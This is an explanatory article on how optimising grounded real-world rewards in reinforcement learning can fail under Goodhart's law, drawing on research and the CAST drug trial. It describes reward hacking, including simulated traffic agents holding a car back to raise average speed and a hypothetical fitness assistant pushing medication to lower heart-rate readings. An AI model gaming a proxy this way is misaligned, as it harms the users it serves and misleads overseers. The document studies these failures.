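# Goodhart risks of using real-world metrics as rewards for reinforcement learning

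## What grounded rewards are and why they are proposed

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its rewards. In chess, the reward comes from the rules, with one point for a win and nothing for a loss. For chatbots, much of it has come from people who read a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A grounded reward comes from a measurement of what happened in the world after the program acted, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam result or a company's profit.

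In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that AI agents should increasingly learn from grounded rewards, over months or years at a stretch. A long-standing worry about this idea is that a measurement can improve while the outcome it was meant to track does not, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. It already causes problems in schools and hospitals that work to targets, and a capable agent may search for ways to raise a number far more thoroughly than any head teacher or hospital manager does.

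### How reinforcement learning works

Silver and Sutton imagine a user who tells an assistant "improve my fitness", and a reward that depends on the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. They don't specify a formula, but a smartwatch could, for example, add up points every morning: one for each beat per minute by which the user's resting heart rate has fallen since the start, one for each hour of sleep, and one for each thousand steps. If the user's resting heart rate has fallen from 68 to 64 beats per minute, and the user slept seven hours and walked 9,000 steps, the assistant earns 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 points.

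The *agent* here is the assistant, the program that makes the decisions. Its *actions* are the things it can do, such as sending a message, drawing up a training plan, setting an alarm or recommending a gym. It observes the watch's readings and the user's replies, and its *reward* is the morning's total. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

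The agent does not aim at tomorrow's points alone. It aims at the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, each one shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With one step per day and γ at 0.9, a point that arrives after thirty days of discounting counts for about 0.04 of a point now, so rewards a month away have almost no effect on the agent's choices. At 0.99 the same point counts for 0.74, and at 0.999 a point a year away still counts for 0.69. The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences still matter in this sum. A common rule of thumb puts it at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives ten, a hundred and a thousand days for those three values. Silver and Sutton want long horizons because some actions bring no benefit at first,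 or even do harm, and help only in aggregate, as when an unfit person takes up running.

Fitness itself is not part of this system. In a set of lecture slides, Sutton describes reward as "goals in terms of experience", and for the agent, a goal can only be a number it receives. Whoever wrote the formula has to judge how well that number represents what the user wanted.

### Rewards from judges and rewards from consequences

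Silver and Sutton contrast grounded rewards with what they call human prejudgement. An expert looks at the agent's action and decides whether it is good, or picks the best of several, before anyone knows what the action will lead to. A reward of that kind is *prejudged*, and it stays prejudged if a model trained to imitate the experts does the rating in their place. A *grounded* reward waits for the consequence and measures it. The essay's main examples, beside the judgement that each would replace, look like this:

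| What people want | Prejudged reward | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better health | An expert rates the advice | Resting heart rate, sleep duration, activity levels |
| Learning a language | An expert rates the teaching | Exam results |
| Less global warming | An expert rates the proposed experiment | Observed carbon dioxide levels |
| A stronger material | An expert rates the proposed experiment | Tensile strength and Young's modulus from a materials simulator |
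| A good cake | An expert rates the recipe | The eater's report of how it tasted |
| Relief from headaches | An expert rates the treatment | The user's report of the pain |

Humans can supply grounded rewards, as the cake and headache examples show. A person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence. A pastry chef who reads the recipe and approves of it supplies a prejudged one. A person's report is grounded if it describes a consequence that has already happened. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's medical advice is therefore grounded if the user has followed the advice and feels better, but prejudged if the user merely finds it convincing.

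The materials example is grounded in a weaker sense than the others because its measurements come from a simulator. An agent trained on them learns the simulator's physics, including its errors.

Silver and Sutton list about two dozen signals that could serve as rewards, including cost, error rates, hunger, productivity, profit, sales, likes, income, crop yields and energy consumption. They also take seriously the idea that a single signal could be enough to produce broad ability. Silver, Singh and colleagues had already hypothesised in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. The reasoning is that a simple goal in a complicated environment can require many skills. For example, a program that maximised a shop's profit would have to learn about prices, suppliers, customers and the weather.

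Silver and Sutton acknowledge, though, that one fixed signal, such as profit, would not give people an AI they could steer towards their own goals. They propose making the reward function itself a neural network, which would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, select and combine the signals relevant to the user's request, and output a single number. It might use heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or Spanish exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the function over time.

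### The case for grounding

An agent that learns from ratings cannot learn a strategy that its raters undervalue, and Silver and Sutton call the resulting ceiling "impenetrable". The ceiling is somewhat higher than it may sound, because people can recognise many things they couldn't produce, such as a good joke. But they are worst at recognising a good strategy when its payoff comes late or by an unfamiliar route. For example, two training plans can look equally sensible on paper even though only one will have worked several months later.

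Hiring more raters averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. A panel of eminent European physicians in 1790 would have rated bloodletting highly, and a larger panel would have given much the same rating with more confidence. A careful count of which patients recovered could have exposed the mistake. Silver and Sutton give a similar example from physics, in which an agent that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Without such contact with the world, they write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

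Grounded feedback is also plentiful. Human raters must be paid and can only read so much before they tire, whereas a watch can record all night. Silver and Sutton believe that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used for training or soon will be, while an agent gains new experience for as long as it acts. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs mechanically. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

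Defenders of grounded rewards can also answer the Goodhart worry by pointing out that a rater's approval is itself only a proxy for what people want, and a model can learn to earn it by flattery or by sounding confident. If every available reward is a proxy, one based on consequences at least depends on what actually happens. Health advice that pleases readers but doesn't improve their health would score well with raters and badly on health data from a watch. This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the flaws of grounded rewards have to be weighed against those of ratings rather than against a perfect reward, which nobody has.

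The evidence for the proposal is narrower than the argument for it. The successes Silver and Sutton cite come largely from areas where the reward and the goal are nearly the same thing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, found strategies that changed how people play, but its reward was for winning, which is what people want from a chess program. Similarly, a proof that passes a proof checker is valid. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this type did not make the leap from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones whose rewards seem ill-defined. Their examples show that learning from outcomes can carry a program past human ability, but they are much weaker evidence about programs whose reward is only correlated with what users want, as resting heart rate is with health.

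### Who is pursuing it

Both men now run companies built on learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment to date, according to Kahn's September article *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026). The company's stated mission is superintelligence, which Kahn says it is committed to reaching through reinforcement learning. Four of its six new cofounders are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's.

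Huang and Lin, writing for the venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in the company, describe its goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. It wants to build a "superlearner" that uses no pre-training or imitation and learns from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". That sounds more like a simulation than like wristwatches and carbon dioxide sensors. The consequences would be real for the agent, but how well they matched consequences for people would depend on the builders, who would also choose what the world rewards.

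Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in mid-2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI company of games programmer John Carmack. Sutton's announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, expresses a belief in reinforcement learning and the view that intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience". The lab's long-term aim is to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Its first research post is about noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that raw experience mixes predictable patterns with a lot of noise, and that standard training methods absorb both. Sutton and Javed propose an algorithm that gives credit only to signals that predict something. Noise is also a problem for grounded rewards,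 such as those based on a cheap watch's estimates of sleep, but removing it doesn't ensure that the signal is the right one to reward.

The founders have said less about what their agents should be rewarded for. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Sutton argued in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls having a goal "a central part of the mind", and Javed says that relying on people to select training data creates a bottleneck that learning from experience would remove. Neither names a reward. The closest statement is Sutton's remark that an intelligent assistant "has to know what you want", and a heart-rate reading does not provide that information.

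### Proxies, goals and two laws

The *goal* of the fitness assistant's user is to be fit. The points are a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal in the reward. These signals are a natural choice because they often go along with fitness: people who get fitter tend to have lower resting heart rates and to walk more. But the formula also awards points in ways that doctors would not endorse. It gives a full point for an eleventh hour in bed, just as it does for a seventh, and it lets a thousand steps make up for an hour of lost sleep.

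The other examples have the same structure. A Spanish exam tests only a small part of what a Spanish speaker can do. Young's modulus measures a material's stiffness, or how strongly it resists stretching, rather than its strength. Ordinary glass is about as stiff as aluminium but is too brittle for aircraft wings.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in the 1975 paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". British officials had hoped to control the money supply by relying on its past relationship with interest rates, but that relationship had broken down. Goodhart concluded, half as a joke, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when officials try to use it to control something. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's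 1997 writing on British universities. Goodhart's wording is more useful here because it identifies the problem as the collapse of a correlation. For example, a low heart rate indicates fitness only because people ordinarily get one by becoming fit, so it stops indicating fitness if an agent finds another way to lower it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a similar law in "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change" (1976). He wrote that relying more heavily on a quantitative social indicator for decisions exposes it to greater "corruption pressures", and also makes it likelier to "distort and corrupt" whatever it was supposed to track. Campbell thus adds a harm that Goodhart's sentence leaves out, which is that trying to move an indicator damages what it measures as well as making the indicator misleading. In one of his examples, school testing, he thought that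 scores could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value and distorted the teaching once the scores became the aim. An educational assistant rewarded for exam results would have scores as its aim from the start.

Both laws describe tendencies in people and institutions, and neither specifies how quickly or how badly things go wrong. Applying them to reinforcement learning takes some care. A teacher under pressure to raise scores usually has other reasons to teach well, such as pride or affection for the children. An agent has only the reward and whatever its earlier training left in it, and a system like Ineffable's superlearner, with no pre-training and no imitation, would have little besides the reward. However, a programmer can rewrite an agent's reward in an afternoon, while changing the incentives in a school system takes far longer.

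Without naming either law, Silver and Sutton compare correcting a bad reward to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone game the system or neglect long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

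## Why a measure and a goal come apart under optimisation

Goodhart observed that correlations collapse under pressure, but he did not work out all the ways this can happen. In the mildest case, an agent that optimises a proxy harder still achieves more of the goal, though less than the proxy indicates. In the worst case, it achieves less of the goal than it would have by choosing at random.

### Four ways the link can break

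Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an assistant tries many training plans for a month each and keeps the one that lowered resting heart rate the most. The winning plan is probably good, but luck probably helped too. For example, the user may have drunk less coffee that month, or the watch may have read slightly low. Choosing the best reading favours both good plans and lucky readings, so the winner is usually less effective than it looked. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every inexact measure contains error that can help an option win.

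*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. Among people who sleep between five and eight hours, longer sleep may go with better health, and a designer could reasonably fit a straight line to the data. An assistant rewarded for sleep duration might then push its user towards eleven hours, where the line no longer holds. Sometimes the formula was always too simple but looked accurate in the middle of the range. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

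*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, drilling exam technique can raise a student's marks in Spanish without improving their Spanish. Prejudged rewards have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to imitate human raters may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

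*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, an agent rewarded for likes could trade likes with other accounts. The second party need not be malicious. In reinforcement learning, the designer creates it by training an agent to pursue the reward. Such an agent can also exploit the other three mechanisms by seeking out noisy readings, extreme values and ways to raise the measure without advancing the goal.

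### The best of a thousand

To work out the regressional case, suppose a training plan has true value U and the watch adds an error E, so the assistant receives only the proxy U + E. U and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average plan is therefore worth 0, and about one plan in six is worth more than 1.

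The assistant tries 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the sum of the plan's true value, U, and an error, E, which are independent and have standard normal distributions. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Since U and E have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen plan has a true value of about 2.3 and an error of about 2.3.

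A user who expected the plan to be worth 4.6 would be disappointed. Still, a plan worth 2.3 is better than about 99% of the plans, and searching more plans continues to find better ones. The best of a million would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. Anyone who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them, in this case by halving the score.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign. The correlation between proxy and goal falls from about 0.7 among all plans to about 0.25 among those that score above 4.6, and it approaches zero as the threshold rises. The measure does stop being a good one in the sense that it is barely useful for ranking the top plans, but raising the threshold still produces better plans. The paper proves that this remains true when the error depends on the goal, provided the two are jointly normal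 and the goal varies more than the error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, and the comforting result depends on that. Imagine a different watch, which reads perfectly in 999 trials out of 1,000. In the remaining trial it malfunctions and adds anything from a hundred to ten thousand points, by an amount that has nothing to do with the plan. For most purposes this glitchy watch is the better one. The average true value of the plan that each watch would select is as follows:

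| Plans tried | With the noisy watch (normal errors) | With the glitchy watch (rare, enormous errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When the assistant chooses among ten or a hundred plans, the glitchy watch does better because its readings are usually exact. With ten thousand plans, the watch has almost certainly malfunctioned in at least one trial, and the assistant picks the plan with the biggest malfunction. That plan is worth no more, on average, than one chosen at random. A designer who had checked the watch on a few dozen plans would have seen no sign of this problem.

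The glitchy watch roughly illustrates a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is light-tailed, so many people are a thousand times as rich as the average person, but nobody is ten times as tall.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses proxies that equal the goal plus an independent error. It distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, in which the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. In one case, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. As optimisation increases, the goal rises to a plateau, which is the weak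 form. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the goal rises, drops sharply, and then returns to its pre-optimisation average.

Heavy tails are harmless if they belong to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options climbs towards 1. If profit is the reward, its highest values are therefore the most reliable when extreme profits usually come from extremely useful products, and the least reliable when they usually come from fraud or from costs that fall on other people. Which of these is true of a particular market can't be worked out from the mathematics alone.

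If the errors are independent of the goal, as assumed so far, optimisation can do no worse in the end than return the goal to its average. If they depend on the goal, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero for every value of the goal, but extreme errors are most common where the goal is very low. Optimising the proxy then makes the goal infinitely bad. Real measures can have a similar pattern on a smaller scale. For example, a low resting heart rate can be a sign of fitness, but severe undernutrition also slows the heart.

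They also simulated a feedback loop like one a deployed agent might create. A recommendation algorithm shows content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm by predicted satisfaction, but their model of the user underestimates the drift. Predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call good. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, achieved only 986, while the best version available would have achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive rather than as evidence about real platforms, which seems fair because the model has only one user and represents taste as a single number.

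### Whether staying close to the original model helps

Developers who train chatbots on ratings usually penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how two models distribute their choices. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail to protect against a faulty reward when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

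A model can keep its original behaviour almost all the time, but once in 100,000 attempts do something that the reward function mistakenly scores at a million. This raises the average reward by ten points while hardly changing the model's behaviour. Under a light-tailed distribution, the original model would produce such a score so rarely that even this small increase in frequency would incur a large penalty. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the mistaken score grows. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift from the original model and no more real value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

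They also proved that relaxing the penalty can increase the goal without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal itself has no upper limit. To find out which case applies in practice, they used an open-source reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. A targeted search for texts with extremely high scores also found none high enough to matter, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

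Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that optimisation improves quality. Gao and colleagues found that chatbots optimised hard against small reward models eventually got worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on the quality of the answer. They give an example in which the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers, and noisy but unbiased for middling ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling answers, because large errors are more common than excellent answers.

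Grounded rewards may be more prone to heavy-tailed errors than prejudged ones. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, which are prejudged rewards, seem to have light tails. But many economic quantities have heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors too. The risk varies among grounded signals. A resting heart rate cannot fall below zero and an exam mark cannot exceed full marks, whereas profit, sales and likes have no obvious ceiling.

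### Why the goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how a measure and a goal can diverge even without noise, because of the limits on what an agent can do.

Suppose a user has ten spare hours a week, which an assistant can fill with exercise or extra sleep. Each hour of exercise improves the user's health by 1, and each hour of sleep improves it by 2. The reward formula reverses these weights, giving 2 points per hour of exercise and 1 per hour of sleep. A learning method that follows the steepest path to more points adds two hours of exercise for every hour of sleep until the ten hours run out. The user then exercises for about 6.7 hours and sleeps an extra 3.3. The assistant gets 16.7 points, and the user's health improves by 13.3.

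From then on, the only way to earn more points is to replace sleep with exercise. The assistant ends with ten hours of exercise and 20 points, but the improvement in health has dropped to 10. The formula was equally wrong throughout, but its error did no visible damage until adding exercise meant cutting sleep.

Karwowski and colleagues give a more general version of this picture. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy gets more reward the further it lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees, training that starts inside the polytope improves both at first.

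When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and its new direction may lead away from the goal. It turns again at each further face, and these turns become riskier as training goes on. Performance on the goal doesn't always fall, though, and a fall is less likely when the angle between proxy and goal is small. If the fitness formula had given slightly more reward for sleep than for exercise, the assistant would have replaced exercise with sleep, and the user's health would have kept improving.

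To measure how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, researchers ran about 30,000 experiments in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to get proxies of varying quality. They increased optimisation pressure by making the agent's choices less random. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as pressure increased. The effect was milder in short-sighted agents.

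That percentage shows that the pattern is common even when no one tries to produce it, but it is not an estimate for real assistants. A human designer would normally choose a better proxy than a random blend. On the other hand, a world of 196 squares has very few of the unintended ways to score well that exist in the real world.

### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the goal. After each step of training, compare how much the proxy improved with how far the policy moved, and stop as soon as

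gain in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward.

The proxy's size is the length of its arrow, which in the fitness example is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. The angle between formula and health is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. While the assistant has hours to fill, it gains 2.24 points per unit of change. Once it starts swapping sleep for exercise, it gains only 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops it just before the user's health begins to suffer. Slow progress on the proxy is a warning sign because it means the path has turned well away from the proxy's direction, and some goal within the allowed angle might now be getting worse.

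The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but by stopping early the agents lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The losses were this large because the rule protects against every goal within the angle θ, including many that nobody holds.

The bigger difficulty is that someone has to supply θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a slower and more expensive assessment of the true reward, such as expert judgement. That could work where experts can assess the whole range of possible behaviour. For an agent that may discover strategies nobody has tried, the experts would have to judge unfamiliar actions before seeing their results, which grounded rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

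### Whether any proxy is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. It proves that when the agent may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. The result still holds if the agent may choose only among policies that already score well on the proxy.

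Picturing directions in a polytope makes the result easier to accept. Unless two directions are identical, some small step always goes forward along one and backward along the other. Random choices let an agent take arbitrarily small steps.

If the agent instead has only a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but finding it is harder than one might expect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic gets more reward than one that cleans the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A reward that ignores differences in the rooms' value can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding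 each equally is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

The theorem establishes that, somewhere among all possible policies, there is a change of policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. It does not show how much the owner would lose or whether training would ever lead to that change, so it does not prove that every proxy leads to disaster, as people sometimes claim. A proxy with an error in the sixth decimal place counts as hackable, and so does one that rewards poisoning the user. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and call for work on proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. Their result does rule out the hope of writing a rough, simplified reward that can never mislead.

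### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better optimisers do more damage with a flawed reward. They trained agents on deliberately flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, COVID-19 pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari video game. They varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing the size of the neural network, and scored them on the intended reward.

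Some of the proxies included the right factors but weighted them wrongly, like the fitness formula with its weights reversed. Others measured only part of the system, or used a different criterion for the intended idea, as in the glucose simulation. In the best-known traffic case, the proxy was the average speed of the cars, while the true reward depended on how long people took to travel. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, but agents with larger networks kept it on the slip road because merging slows the other cars. This raised the average speed, even though the waiting car made no progress.

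The true reward fell in five of the nine combinations of simulation and proxy. In four of those five, it fell abruptly when agents passed a certain level of capability and switched to a different kind of behaviour. A developer who had tested only the weaker agents would have had no reason to expect the drop.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The agents were small networks trained for a single simulation, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not a failure rate for present-day systems. The abrupt changes are more useful to know about because they make it risky to extrapolate from weak agents to strong ones. Skalse and colleagues mention another example, in which an agent controlling a simulated running animal discovered a cartwheel so effective that it broke the simulator. Gao and colleagues similarly warned that the regularities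 they had measured might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward, which the models they studied were too weak to do.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A proxy is safest when it ranks all available policies in the same order as the goal does. The rewards for chess and formal proof do this, but heart rate, exam results and profit don't, so using them as rewards requires other safeguards.

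One option is to restrict what the agent may do. If an assistant must choose from twenty training plans that doctors have approved, the proxy has to rank only those twenty, and even the worst choice is a plan doctors accept. However, the assistant can no longer discover a plan the doctors would have overlooked, which was the main argument for learning from consequences.

A designer can also limit the errors by bounding the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that this prevents the catastrophic outcome that heavy tails can cause. But for a trading agent, a bound would remove the difference in reward between a bad day and bankruptcy. A bound also doesn't help if the agent can reach the maximum reward in a harmful way.

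Where heavy-tailed errors remain, the agent should not be too selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of health or learning come close to that, and a reinforcement learning agent may search through millions of options.

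A more modest aim is for optimisation to leave people no worse off than before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a definition of hacking based on this aim, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the existing policy did. The reversed fitness formula passes this test because ten hours of exercise is still better than doing nothing. *Correlated Proxies* also proposes preventing such hacking by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already trust.

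The same proxy can be safe for one agent and unsafe for another, depending on what actions each can take. For example, an assistant might be rewarded for lowering the heart rate that a user's watch records. If it can only send encouraging messages, it has few ways to do this except by getting the user to exercise. An assistant that can also order medicines has a quicker way, and the watch would record the same improvement.

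## Moving an indicator without moving the outcome

Ivabradine, a medicine that slows the heart by acting on its natural pacemaker, lowers the resting rate by about ten beats per minute. Under the fitness formula, an assistant that got its user to take ivabradine would earn about ten extra points every morning, as many as it would earn for persuading the user to walk another 10,000 steps a day. Whether the drug would make the user any healthier depends on why a low resting heart rate is associated with good health.

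### Why an indicator predicts health

Heart rate may itself affect health. If a fast pulse gradually damages a weak heart, slowing the pulse protects the heart. A pill that slows it should then do about as much good as exercise, provided the pill has no harmful effects of its own.

Alternatively, heart rate and health may share a cause. Regular exercise slows the resting heart, but it also improves the muscles, the blood vessels and the way the body handles sugar, and these other changes may be what prevents illness. If so, slowing the heart with a pill does nothing for the user's health.

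As long as nobody intervenes, both cases can produce the same data, in which people with slower hearts live longer. A watch company with ten million customers couldn't use that correlation to tell the cases apart, and another ten million wouldn't help. Someone has to change people's heart rates and see what happens to their health.

In the simplest case, where effects just add up, a treatment changes health by

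a × b + c

where a is the treatment's effect on the indicator, b is the indicator's effect on health, and c is whatever the treatment does to health by other routes. A reward based on the indicator depends only on a. If the indicator and health merely share a cause, b is zero, however strong the correlation between them.

### What makes a surrogate valid

In medical research, a *surrogate* is an indicator that stands in for a slower or rarer outcome. Researchers use surrogates because trials that wait for heart attacks and deaths take years. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic definition in 1989. *Informed decision‐making* explains that he required a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

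*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The last condition is much more demanding: the surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. In symbols,

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

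For heart rate, this means that someone who reached 60 beats per minute by running would need to have the same risk of a heart attack as someone who reached it by taking ivabradine. An indicator can meet this condition for one treatment but not for another.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, suppose researchers compare two patients with heart rates of 60 beats a minute, one on ivabradine and one on a placebo. Without the drug, the first patient's heart rate would probably be about 70, so that patient may be less fit to begin with. Comparing people who happen to have the same reading is different from setting the reading by experiment. *Reporting of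 surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

The worst failure is the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when c is harmful enough to outweigh any benefit from a × b. The paper's example is a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

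### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the drugs saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, CAST enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats per hour.

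The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. If a drug suppressed the extra beats, as it did in about three-quarters of patients, they assigned the patient at random to that drug or a placebo. They stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, when too many patients taking them died. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals for these two drugs after an average of ten months, which break down by cause like this:

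| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in all of these patients before the main trial began, so a designer checking the indicator for each patient would have seen only success. Even deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs seemed to be controlling, increased.

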